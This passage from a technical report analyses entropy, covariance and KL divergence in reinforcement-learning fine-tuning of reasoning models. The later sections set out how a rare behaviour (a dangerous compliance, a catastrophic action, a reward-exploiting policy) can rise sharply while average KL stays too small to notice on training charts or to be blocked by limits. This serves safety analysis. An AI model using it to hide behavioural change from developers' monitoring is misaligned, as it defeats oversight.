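A group can exceed 100% because gradients from different tokens partly cancel, and because an average over a small group isn't diluted by the many confident tokens. The gradient from improbable tokens was the largest and the closest in direction to the full update. The gradient from high-entropy tokens was almost as large, but no closer in direction to the full update than the gradient from the most probable tokens. The improbable and high-entropy groups overlap, but masking by entropy would train the model in a noticeably different direction from masking by probability.

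### Why entropy falls with reward

Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, reinforcement learning tends to make a model more certain very quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came within the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. An exponential curve fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and validation score $R$:

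$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The curve reaches its ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy is zero. Using values of $a$ and $b$ from the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the scores of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point. They caution that the relation may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other models or with off-policy data.

The mechanism follows from the derivative of entropy with respect to a logit, which is $-p_j(\log p_j + H)$. Summing over all the logits gives

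$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_j p_j(\log p_j+H)\,\delta_j = -\mathrm{Cov}_p\big(\log p,\ \delta\big)$$

Policy-gradient training raises the logits of tokens with high advantages, so entropy falls when the likely tokens have higher advantages and rises when the unlikely ones do. At a 90/10 choice, moving the log-odds by 0.1 towards the likely token lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats, and an equal move the other way raises it by about the same amount.

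When a choice between two tokens is split 50/50, the covariance is zero, so entropy hardly changes at first, although the gradient and the KL are at their largest. For a given small change in log-odds, entropy falls fastest when the split is about 82/18. The entropy at that split is 0.47 nats, well below Wang and colleagues' cut-off for forking tokens.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising a single token's logit reduces entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy in nats, and increases entropy if the probability is below that. At the forking-token cut-off of 0.672 nats, this threshold is 0.51. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses the whole update from one sampled token, and expresses the change in entropy as the advantage multiplied by a quantity that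 depends only on the token and its context. Each factor can be positive or negative, which gives four cases, and reversing the sign of the advantage reverses the effect on entropy.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested this scheme by training with GRPO on only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. Entropy collapsed rapidly with correct responses alone and stayed high with wrong responses alone. They reason that a model mostly samples likely tokens, so rewarding correct responses mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely.

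That is probably not the whole explanation. For a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward, the first update has the same expected direction whether training uses only correct responses or only wrong ones, because raising the total probability of right answers lowers the total probability of wrong ones. The difference must come from chance, from repeated updates on one batch, or from how training weights different problems. Chance alone could explain much of it, because a reinforced token becomes more likely to appear and be reinforced again, while a penalised token appears less often, so its decline slows.

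### How few tokens carry the covariance

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that restrict only tokens with high covariance. A token's share of the covariance across a batch is its log-probability's deviation from the batch average multiplied by its advantage's deviation from the batch average. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of the tokens with positive covariance. KL-Cov adds a penalty on the tokens with the highest covariance, based on how far the current policy has diverged from the policy that generated the batch.

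Later papers give different figures for the share of tokens KL-Cov should affect. *Two is better than one* (2026) gives 2% and credits the setting to Cui and colleagues, while *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists 0.02%. One of these figures may come from confusing a fraction with a percentage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reinforcement learning, uses a ratio of 0.0002 (also 0.02%) for Clip-Cov.

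Even the larger share leaves 98% of the tokens under the ordinary objective. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation for an open-source training library, Cui and colleagues report that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline after the baseline had levelled off. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Restraining a few tokens can therefore slow the entropy collapse considerably, but the other tokens may also have contributed to it.

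*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measured the concentration of positive covariance separately for successful and failed prefixes (the text before a token). Across several training methods, the top 1% of tokens by covariance accounted for 70.4% to 99.3% of the positive covariance after failed prefixes, but only 4.6% to 18.2% after successful ones. In some runs, ties at the cut-off put more than 1% of tokens in this top group. With the GTPO method, the cut-off for failed prefixes included 58% to 59% of the tokens.

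The shape of the logarithm plausibly explains this contrast. In a correct response, positive covariance comes from confident tokens, whose log-probabilities can be only slightly above average because they can't exceed zero, so many tokens each contribute a little. In a wrong response, it comes from improbable tokens, whose log-probabilities can be far below average, so a few dominate the total. The claim that a minority of tokens drives the collapse therefore describes wrong responses better than correct ones.

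### Corrections to the covariance law

The law applies to the alternatives at a single position, but the batch covariance pools positions with very different entropies. Hao and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of Cui and colleagues' estimate. Suppose the model samples one side of a 50/50 choice in a batch with an average entropy of 0.3 nats. The token is less probable than the batch average, so the pooled estimate implies that rewarding it will raise entropy, although the first-order effect at that position is zero.

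Hao and colleagues therefore derive a formula that uses each position's own entropy. For a context $s$ and learning rate $\eta$, it is

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\frac{\eta}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}}\,A}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\;\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(\log\pi+H(s)\big)\right]$$

where $L$ is the total number of tokens in the group and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 when clipping removes the token's update and 1 otherwise. The factor $1-\pi$ is the push on the drawn token's own logit, and $-\pi(\log\pi+H)$ is the effect of that logit on entropy. The formula omits the smaller pushes on the other logits.

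In GRPO training of three Qwen models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured changes in entropy, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the pooled covariance. Its ordinary correlation was only about 0.4, so it leaves much of the token-by-token variation unexplained. Hao and colleagues also stress their formula's very small squared error, but the changes themselves are so small that always guessing zero might do nearly as well.

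The formula helps explain why some remedies backfire. Entropy tends to change more at high-entropy positions, whether it is rising or falling. Increasing the advantages at these positions, as Cheng and colleagues did, therefore speeds up a fall in entropy that has already begun. Hao and colleagues observed this faster collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' run, which ended with half the baseline's entropy. Loosening the upper clipping limit raises entropy because training can then reward more of the improbable tokens, while loosening the lower limit reduces entropy because training can then suppress more of them.

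*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from one step to the next. It suggests that the optimiser is responsible, since the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually train with methods such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update according to its past gradients.

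*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports much better agreement. Across 44 intervals between saved checkpoints, from 11 runs that hadn't failed, its covariance approximation predicted the direction of the change in entropy 42 times and explained 94% of the variance. The timescale may account for much of the disagreement, because noise in single steps can average out between checkpoints while the effect of a persistent link between confidence and success accumulates. On this evidence, the covariance law describes the trend over a run fairly well but poorly predicts what one update will do at one token.

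### How clipping changes the balance

After the first update on a batch, a token's gradient also depends on its importance ratio, and clipping may remove it altogether. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* examines how this changes the balance between common and rare tokens. It treats an update as adding random changes to the logits, uncorrelated with one another and equal in variance. To first order, the variance of the importance ratio $r$ for a token with probability $\pi$ is then

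$$\mathrm{Var}(r\mid\pi) \approx \kappa^2(1-\pi)^2$$

where $\kappa$ reflects the size of the update. A fit to 54,173 tokens gave an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. On the fitted curve, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for a very rare token and 0.008 for one with a probability of 90%. A clipping limit of 0.2 is about 3 standard deviations away for the rare token and 25 for the common one.

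As a model takes more updates from the same batch, the probability ratios spread out and clipping removes many more of the low-probability tokens. In the paper's DAPO runs with 16 updates per batch, clipping removed 35% to 50% of tokens with a probability below 0.4, but only 5% to 15% of those above 0.8. In Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on mathematics, low-probability tokens had much larger gradients than high-probability tokens when training was nearly on-policy. When training was more off-policy, the contribution of low-probability tokens fell sharply and high-probability tokens dominated, which the paper calls a gradient dominance reversal.

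The paper also derives a formula for the average push $G$ on the logit of a token with probability $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid\pi] = (1-\pi)\,\mu(\pi)\,h(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $\log r$, $\mu$ measures how strongly the advantage is linked to changes in the ratio, and $h$ combines the spread of the ratios with the effect of clipping. The derivation assumes that the ratio has a log-normal distribution and that the advantage is an exact linear function of $\log r$. The second assumption is very strong, because with a right-or-wrong reward the advantages in a group take only two values, and every token in a response has the same advantage. The formula also gives an average push of zero at the first update, when every ratio is 1, although models do learn from that update.

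The formula supports the reversal less well than the measurements do. With constant $\mu$ and clipping limits of 0.2, as in the paper's illustration, a token with a probability of 10% has 729 times the average push of a 90% token when the spread is very small. The factor falls to about 130 when the rare token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3, and is still nearly 100 at 0.5. Clipping narrows the gap, but the common token doesn't overtake the rare one at any spread close to these. The formal result doesn't give the spread at which it would, because it assumes that common tokens dominate at some off-policy degree and concludes that a crossing point must exist below it.

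Clipping changes the direction of the update as well as its size. The ordinary clipped update was nearly the same size as an on-policy gradient (100% against 98%), but the mean angle between them was 47.4°, a difference that a training curve of gradient size alone would not show. Removing clipping made the gradient about 200 times larger and did not restore the on-policy direction.

### Whether the reversal explains the conflicting experiments

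Yang and colleagues found that damping improbable tokens helped, while Wang and colleagues found that training on uncertain positions helped. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* attributes the disagreement to the number of updates made from each batch, which was 2 for Yang and 16 for Wang. With 2 updates, rare tokens dominate and add noise, so damping them steadies training. Clipping has already removed many of these tokens when there are 16 updates, and damping the rest discards useful signal.

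In the paper's plot, clipped tokens are concentrated where both probability and entropy are low. An entropy mask already excludes these tokens.

The same paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with both methods, using either 2 or 16 updates per batch. Going from 2 updates to 16 lowered average accuracy by 7 points for the combination of Yang and colleagues' two methods and by only 0.4 points for the entropy mask, as the explanation predicts. But ordinary DAPO scored higher than either method at both settings, so the experiment didn't reproduce the gains that the explanation was meant to reconcile. The experiment also limited responses to 3,072 tokens, compared with 20,480 in Wang and colleagues' runs, and Wang and colleagues had found a gain of only half a point at a similar model size. The number of updates per batch is a credible reason why a method that works in one training recipe fails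 in another, but the large gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters still need a test in which only that number changes.

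## The least KL divergence that a change of behaviour can cost

The size of the gradient affects which predictions training moves most easily, but not how far they have to move before the model behaves differently. For anything that a response either does or doesn't do, such as refusing or reaching the right answer, the minimum KL divergence between the trained model and the reference policy depends only on how often each of them does it.

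### The lower bound

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the reference policy shows some behaviour with probability $p$ and the trained model shows it with probability $q$. The sequence-level KL then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) + q\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{with}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{without}}$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

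$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{with}}$ measures how differently the two models distribute probability among the responses that show the behaviour, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{without}}$ does the same for the other responses. Neither can be negative, so the total is at least $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$. The split is the KL chain rule again, applied as if each model first sampled whether the response would show the behaviour and then sampled the response itself.

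Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove a more general version in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, a paper on choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Their version holds for any score between 0 and 1, with the two average scores in place of $p$ and $q$, so it also covers a grader that gives partial marks.

The table applies the formula to some changes of behaviour. The figures are original calculations.

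| Reference probability | Trained probability | Minimum KL (nats) | Average per token in a 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.64 | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.0028 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.50 | 0.0045 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 0.0001 |
| One in a million | 99% | 13.6 | 0.0136 |

The response's length doesn't appear in the formula, so the minimum is the same for 10 tokens as for 10,000. Over 10,000 tokens, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, which is more than enough for every change in the table except the last.

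In the fifth row, the behaviour becomes 10,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the trained model's responses, and only 1% of those show the behaviour. Each of them has a log-ratio of $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, so together they contribute 0.09 nats to the average. The other 99% are slightly less probable than before, which lowers the total to 0.08 nats.

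### The policy that reaches the minimum

The minimum can be reached in principle. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) shows that, of all the language models whose responses have a given feature at a given frequency, exactly one is closest to the original model in KL divergence. It is the original model with the probabilities of its responses reweighted.

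For a single yes-or-no behaviour, the reweighting multiplies the probability of every response that shows the behaviour by $q/p$, and that of every other response by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. For a change from 1% to 50%, the multipliers are 50 and about 0.505. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{with}}$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{without}}$ are both zero.

Khalifa and colleagues also use an identity that gives the excess cost of any other policy. If $\pi^*$ is the reweighted model and $\pi$ is any model with the same frequency of the behaviour, then

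$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The excess is exactly the model's divergence from the cheapest policy.

If the behaviour has to appear every time, the reweighting discards every response without it and rescales the rest. The result is the reference policy conditioned on the behaviour, and its KL divergence from the original reference policy is $\ln(1/p)$. Khalifa and colleagues report that the word "US" appeared in about 0.7% of GPT-2's outputs and "amusing" in about 0.006%. Making GPT-2 use "US" in every output would therefore require a KL divergence of at least 5.0 nats, and "amusing" would require at least 9.7.

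The same two solutions are standard in physics. *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) derives conditioning as the smallest change that satisfies a hard constraint, and exponential reweighting as the smallest change that produces a required average. In reinforcement learning, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. When the reward is either right or wrong, this gives the two multipliers above, and the strength of the penalty sets $q$.

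### Where the cheapest policy differs from the reference

The conditioned reference can still generate text one token at a time. Let $V(y_{<t})$ be the probability that the reference policy will end up showing the behaviour if it continues from the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned policy's next-token probabilities are

$$\pi^*(v\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid y_{<t})\;\frac{V(y_{<t},v)}{V(y_{<t})}$$

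Each token's probability changes by the same factor as the token changes the chance of the behaviour. If that chance is 50% before the token, a token that raises it to 90% becomes 1.8 times as likely, and one that lowers it to 10% becomes a fifth as likely. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) derives a more general form of this rule, in which the optimal weight on a partial text is the expected value of its possible continuations.

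If none of the options at a position changes $V$, every ratio is 1 and the position adds no KL divergence. This holds for an even choice between "so" and "thus" as well as for routine algebra. It also holds when the target is a frequency below 100%, because the multipliers then depend on the text only through $V$. The policy with the least KL divergence can therefore leave thousands of uncertain positions unchanged. Its KL divergence comes from pivotal tokens, which may have high or low entropy.

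### How much a confident position can contribute

There is nevertheless a connection with entropy. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, consider how the next-token distribution at a position would look if the final outcome were already known. For each outcome, they take the KL divergence of this hindsight distribution from the model's ordinary one. Averaged over outcomes, the divergence equals the mutual information between the token and the outcome, which measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. This can't exceed the token entropy:

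$$V\,\mathrm{KL}(h_1\,\|\,\pi) + (1-V)\,\mathrm{KL}(h_0\,\|\,\pi) = I \le H$$

Here $h_1$ is the next-token distribution given that the behaviour will occur, $h_0$ is the distribution given that it won't, and $V$ is the chance that it will.

When a model is nearly certain of its next token, that token gives almost no information about whether the answer will be right. If the choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, the information is at most 0.008 nats. He et al. describe entropy as an upper bound on the credit a token can deserve, and stress that a high-entropy token may still deserve little.

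The ceiling applies to an average, however, and the average counts each outcome as often as the model produces it. Training may push towards an outcome that the model almost never produces. Rearranging the inequality gives a limit for the outcome that matters (an original step, not one from He and colleagues):

$$\mathrm{KL}(h_1\,\|\,\pi) \le \frac{H}{V}$$

At the 99.9/0.1 position, the limit is a negligible 0.016 nats if the model succeeds half the time, but 7.9 nats if it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

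For example, suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and then always refuses, while any other opening always leads it to comply. Conditioning on compliance moves all the probability to the rare openings, which gives a KL divergence of $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, at that one position. Conditioning on refusal gives about 0.001 nats. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, these average to 0.008 nats, exactly the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying. The information bound therefore holds even though the opening fully determines whether the model complies.

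When an outcome is already common, the policy that makes it more likely with the least KL divergence makes most of its changes at positions where the model's entropy is high. But an outcome can also be rare because the model gives nearly all its probability to a different token at one position. Nearly all the KL divergence can then come from that position, even though its entropy is almost zero.

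He and colleagues tested the connection with entropy by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group of tokens at a time, dividing tokens by whether the response was correct and whether their entropy was above average (uncertain) or not (confident). With correct responses, training on the confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the uncertain ones to reach the same single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024. With wrong responses, learning from the uncertain tokens was about 1.5 times faster. The information bound would predict these results, but the small gradients at confident positions could also explain them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

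### A measurement of where outcomes are decided

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, measure a position's effect on the outcome by what they call its forking value. This is the variance of the success probability over the tokens that the model might choose next:

$$\nu_t = \mathrm{Var}_{v\sim\pi}\big[V(y_{<t},v)\big]$$

They prove that the expected forking values along a response add up to $V_1(1-V_1)$, where $V_1$ is the model's chance of solving the problem before it writes anything. If the model succeeds half the time, the total is 0.25, however long its responses are. They also show that a forking value can't exceed half the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, so it is small wherever entropy is low.

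Forking values also show where the cheapest policy puts its KL divergence when the change in behaviour is small. The following approximation is an original derivation. To raise the success probability by a small amount $\Delta$, the cheapest policy multiplies the odds of success slightly. This changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to how far the token moves the success probability from its current value. By the variance approximation for small updates, the KL divergence at position $t$ is then

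$$\mathrm{KL}_t \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\,[V_1(1-V_1)]^2}\;\nu_t$$

The sum over positions is $\Delta^2/\big(2V_1(1-V_1)\big)$, which matches $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ for a small change. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% requires 0.0002 nats of KL divergence, and each position contributes to this total in proportion to its forking value.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the forking values of Qwen3-8B-Base by branching on several next tokens at sampled positions and letting the model finish each branch. In correct responses, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. In wrong responses, the top 20% accounted for 63%. So if the model improved slightly with the least possible KL divergence, about two-thirds of that divergence would fall on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

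Most of this concentration comes from how likely the model is to choose differently, not from how much the choice matters. Zhao and colleagues found no clear trend in the effect of choosing differently among tokens below the top 2.5%, but the effect was about six times larger in the top 0.25%, which is about two tokens per response. The measurement covers only the next tokens they branched on, so it leaves out alternatives too rare to be among them. Forking value would also miss the refusal in the example above, because the variance at that position is only 0.001, even though the choice there decides the whole outcome.

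Zhao and colleagues then used the pattern to weight tokens during training, giving a token less weight the lower it ranks in entropy within its response. On the data order they used for comparisons, the method beat DAPO by 5 points on a standard set of mathematics problems and by 9 and 10 points on AIME 2024 and 2025. Assigning the same weights to tokens at random gained only 1 to 4 points. That control was a single run, but it suggests ranking by entropy contributes more than uneven weighting does.

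### One fork in a thousand tokens

This report's own calculations use an invented example, a 1,000-token response in which the reference policy reaches one 50/50 fork. The policy succeeds 90% of the time after the first branch and 10% of the time after the second, so its overall success rate is 50%.

Suppose training moves the fork to 99/1 in favour of the better branch and changes nothing else. The success rate becomes $0.99\times0.9 + 0.01\times0.1$, or 89%. The KL divergence is 0.64 nats, all of it at the fork. Averaged over the response's 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0006 nats per token.

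The formula gives a minimum of 0.35 nats for reaching 89% success, which is less than the 99/1 fork requires. The policy that achieves this minimum moves the fork only to about 81/19. It makes the rest of the improvement later in the response, at whatever tokens separate the successes from the failures within each branch. The conditioned reference would succeed every time with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, barely more than that of the 99/1 fork. Of this, 0.37 nats would come from moving the fork to 90/10 and 0.33 nats from changes at later tokens.

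If the reference policy instead takes the better branch only 0.1% of the time, its success rate is about 10%. Moving this fork to 99/1 in favour of the better branch still gives an 89% success rate, but the KL divergence is 6.8 nats, or 0.007 per token. The policy with the lowest KL divergence for the same success rate needs only 1.7 nats, because it mostly raises the probability of the 10% of common-branch responses that already succeed.

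When the reference policy almost always opens with a refusal, compliance requires a large KL divergence only if the policy has no likelier way to comply than opening differently. If it sometimes opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous answer anyway, the minimum KL divergence depends on the combined probability of all responses that give that answer. An estimate based on the first token alone would be too high.

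### Averaging over episodes

Averaging the KL divergence over many prompts makes the increase a developer sees even smaller when the behaviour changes only in a rare situation. Suppose a situation arises in one episode in 1,000, and training raises the probability of some behaviour in that situation from 1% to 99%. If the model is otherwise unchanged, the KL divergence in that situation is 4.5 nats, which adds 0.0045 nats to the average per episode. With episodes of 1,000 tokens, the average per token rises by 0.0000045 nats.

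No one could pick out a change of that size on a training chart that also includes the divergence from ordinary learning. A limit on the average divergence wouldn't prevent it either. A limit of 0.1 nats per episode would allow a divergence of 100 nats in a situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes, provided the model matched the reference model everywhere else.

A KL penalty in the training objective behaves differently from a limit on the average. When the situation is rare, the penalty and any reward for the behaviour shrink by the same factor in the overall objective, so the full 4.5 nats still counts against the full reward within that situation. Rarity therefore weakens monitoring more than it weakens the penalty. However, the training objective doesn't measure divergence at all in situations that never arise in training.

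### What a small KL divergence does rule out

The same inequality works in the other direction. If the KL divergence is known to be at most $D$, it limits how common a rare behaviour can have become. Garivier and colleagues use a simple lower bound on $\mathrm{kl}$ which, in the notation used here, becomes $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) \ge q\ln(1/p) - \ln 2$. Rearranging gives

$$q \le \frac{D+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

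With a divergence of 1 nat, a behaviour that the reference policy shows one time in a billion can't rise above about 8%. Solving $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=D$ directly gives tighter limits, which are original calculations:

| Total KL divergence (nats) | Highest frequency if the reference probability is one in a million | If it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
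| 10 | 76% | 52% |

If the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.1 nats, a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion probability under that policy has to stay below 1%, whatever the reward. If the reference policy gives a behaviour zero probability, no finite KL divergence allows it. Distances that ignore the logarithm of the probability don't impose these limits.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that KL regularisation keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This is true only if the permitted divergence is small compared with $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the outcome's probability under the base policy. A catastrophic action whose probability rises from one in a billion to 5.9% is no longer "very unlikely". If the permitted divergence is above 20.7 nats, the model could take that action every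 time.

The table also shows that the protection improves slowly as a behaviour gets rarer. If the behaviour is 1,000 times rarer under the reference policy, the highest frequency it can reach at a given KL divergence falls by less than half.

If a behaviour is rare enough, however, producing it even occasionally requires a large KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. Llama 2-chat, Meta's chat model, assigned the best sequence they found a log-probability of about −1,340 nats, or odds of roughly one in $10^{582}$. They approximate the KL divergence needed to show a behaviour of probability $p$ in a fraction $\alpha$ of responses as $\alpha\ln(\alpha/p)$. A policy that produced this sequence in just 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward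 would rise by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty is effective against nonsense of this kind.

Coherent behaviours are more worrying, and the reference policy may not assign them such low probability. Cohen and colleagues argue this for an idealised reference policy, a Bayesian predictor conditioned on the actions of trusted people. It considers every computable explanation of those actions and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. For each explanation, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts a policy that obtains near-maximal reward.

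Observations before the event can't distinguish an agent that will switch policies from one that won't, so the predictor must still assign the switch some probability. If the switch adds $b$ bits to the program, that probability is at least about $2^{-b}$, and switching adds at most about $0.69b$ nats of KL divergence over the agent's whole lifetime. For a 100-bit switch, the limit is about 69 nats, even if the agent follows the new policy for the rest of its existence. The average per action could therefore become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows.

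The theorem shows why a low KL total is not reassuring in itself, but it doesn't give the probability that an actual language model assigns to any dangerous behaviour, since no trained network is an ideal Bayesian predictor. The limit on $q$ is only as strong as the evidence that $p$ is tiny, so someone has to estimate $p$ for each behaviour of concern, probably from far fewer than a billion samples.

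### Why real training is unlikely to find the minimum

Training is not guaranteed to find the policy that achieves a change with the least KL divergence, and that policy can be hard to reach even when it is known exactly. Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women. They trained it towards the reweighted model, in which half would be about women. By the formula, that change needs only 0.65 nats, but at the end of training the share was about 36%.

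They also compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on 17 simpler goals, such as including a particular word or writing in a positive tone. With no KL penalty, the model soon met the goals but moved very far from GPT-2, and some of its "very positive" text repeated the same few words. A penalty helped, but the model could still end up producing only a few outputs. In one set of 10,000 samples, two openings accounted for about 80% of the text. The reweighted model would have kept GPT-2's variety among positive texts, so most of the remaining divergence was probably unrelated to tone.

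*Sparse but Critical* provides a rough comparison for reasoning, with a DAPO model whose accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.2% to 44.8%. For a response to a randomly chosen problem, the formula gives a minimum KL divergence of 0.48 nats for this change. The 280 effective swaps that reproduced the gain can't be converted into a KL total, but a model whose token preferences have changed at hundreds of positions probably has a divergence well above half a nat. That would be unsurprising, since nothing in DAPO's objective favours reaching the same accuracy with less divergence.

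Directing the updates at forks doesn't necessarily reduce KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues took three checkpoints from a CreditFilter run and trained each for five more steps, once with fork-focused weights and once with uniform ones. The fork-focused updates moved the model's predictions 1.4 to 2.3 times as far in token-level KL, although they moved the network's weights no further. The ratio was 0.86 when they started from a DAPO checkpoint. The comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy each version gained per nat, so it doesn't show which was closer to the minimum KL divergence.

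Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about policies that exploit errors in the reward. Such policies can exist at very low KL divergence, but many other kinds of policy also score well, and training dynamics determine which kind a developer gets.

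## What a KL penalty permits when the reward is wrong

A KL penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from the reference model, so the policy gains by diverging wherever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Rewards rarely match exactly what a developer wants, and at the penalty strengths developers commonly use, an error in the reward doesn't have to be large to outweigh the penalty.

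### The odds at the optimum

The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.04 and one of two responses has a reward 1 higher than the other, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. A behaviour that the reference policy shows one time in a billion would then appear in 98.6% of responses. This happens because making the behaviour universal takes 20.7 nats of KL divergence, and the penalty for that at this $\beta$ is 0.83, less than the reward of 1.

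The table gives the optimum for a behaviour that earns 1 more than everything else. The figures are original calculations.

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | One in a million becomes | One in a billion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | over 99.99% | 98.6% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{434}$ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

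The change from rare to near-certain is abrupt. With $\beta$ at 0.04, an extra reward of 0.6 raises the one-in-a-billion behaviour to only 0.3% of responses. An extra reward of 0.83 raises it to about half, and an extra reward of 1 to nearly all. A developer who tests a penalty against modest errors in the reward could therefore see no sign of what a slightly larger error would do.

### Penalty strengths in published runs

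The value of 0.04 comes from *DeepSeekMath*. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) reports that it was also the default in TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library. Shah and colleagues used 0.1 in some of their runs. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001, the same value as *DeepSeek-R1*, to train a language model on grade-school mathematics. *ARMOR* (2026) went as high as 1 in a stress test.

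The penalty weighted by a reported $\beta$ doesn't always measure distance from a trusted model. In smaller experiments that trained models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and penalized distance from the version of the model that had generated the current batch. That penalty kept training stable, and GRPO's error grew without it, but it doesn't keep the model close to any fixed starting point.

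GRPO also rescales the reward by dividing it by the standard deviation within each group. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) shows that, with very large groups and no clipping, the exponent becomes the standardised reward divided by $\beta$. The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most 0.5, so a right answer's standardised reward is at least 2 higher than a wrong one's. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, this multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by at least $e^{50}$, compared with $e^{25}$ without standardisation.

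Vojnovic and Yun describe this effect as a weaker penalty, with strength $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As a model settles on one answer, $\sigma$ shrinks, so the penalty weakens. Standardising also removes information about the size of an error. If a reward model scores one of two answers 0.001 points higher and the scores don't otherwise vary, GRPO treats the gap exactly as it would a gap of one point.

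*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the older arrangement subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The placement matters because GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation. If the penalty were part of the reward, this division would rescale both, but in GRPO it rescales only the reward.

GRPO's usual KL estimate changes the form of the optimum as well, because its gradient belongs to the divergence with the two models exchanged. Vojnovic and Yun derive the policy at which training would settle:

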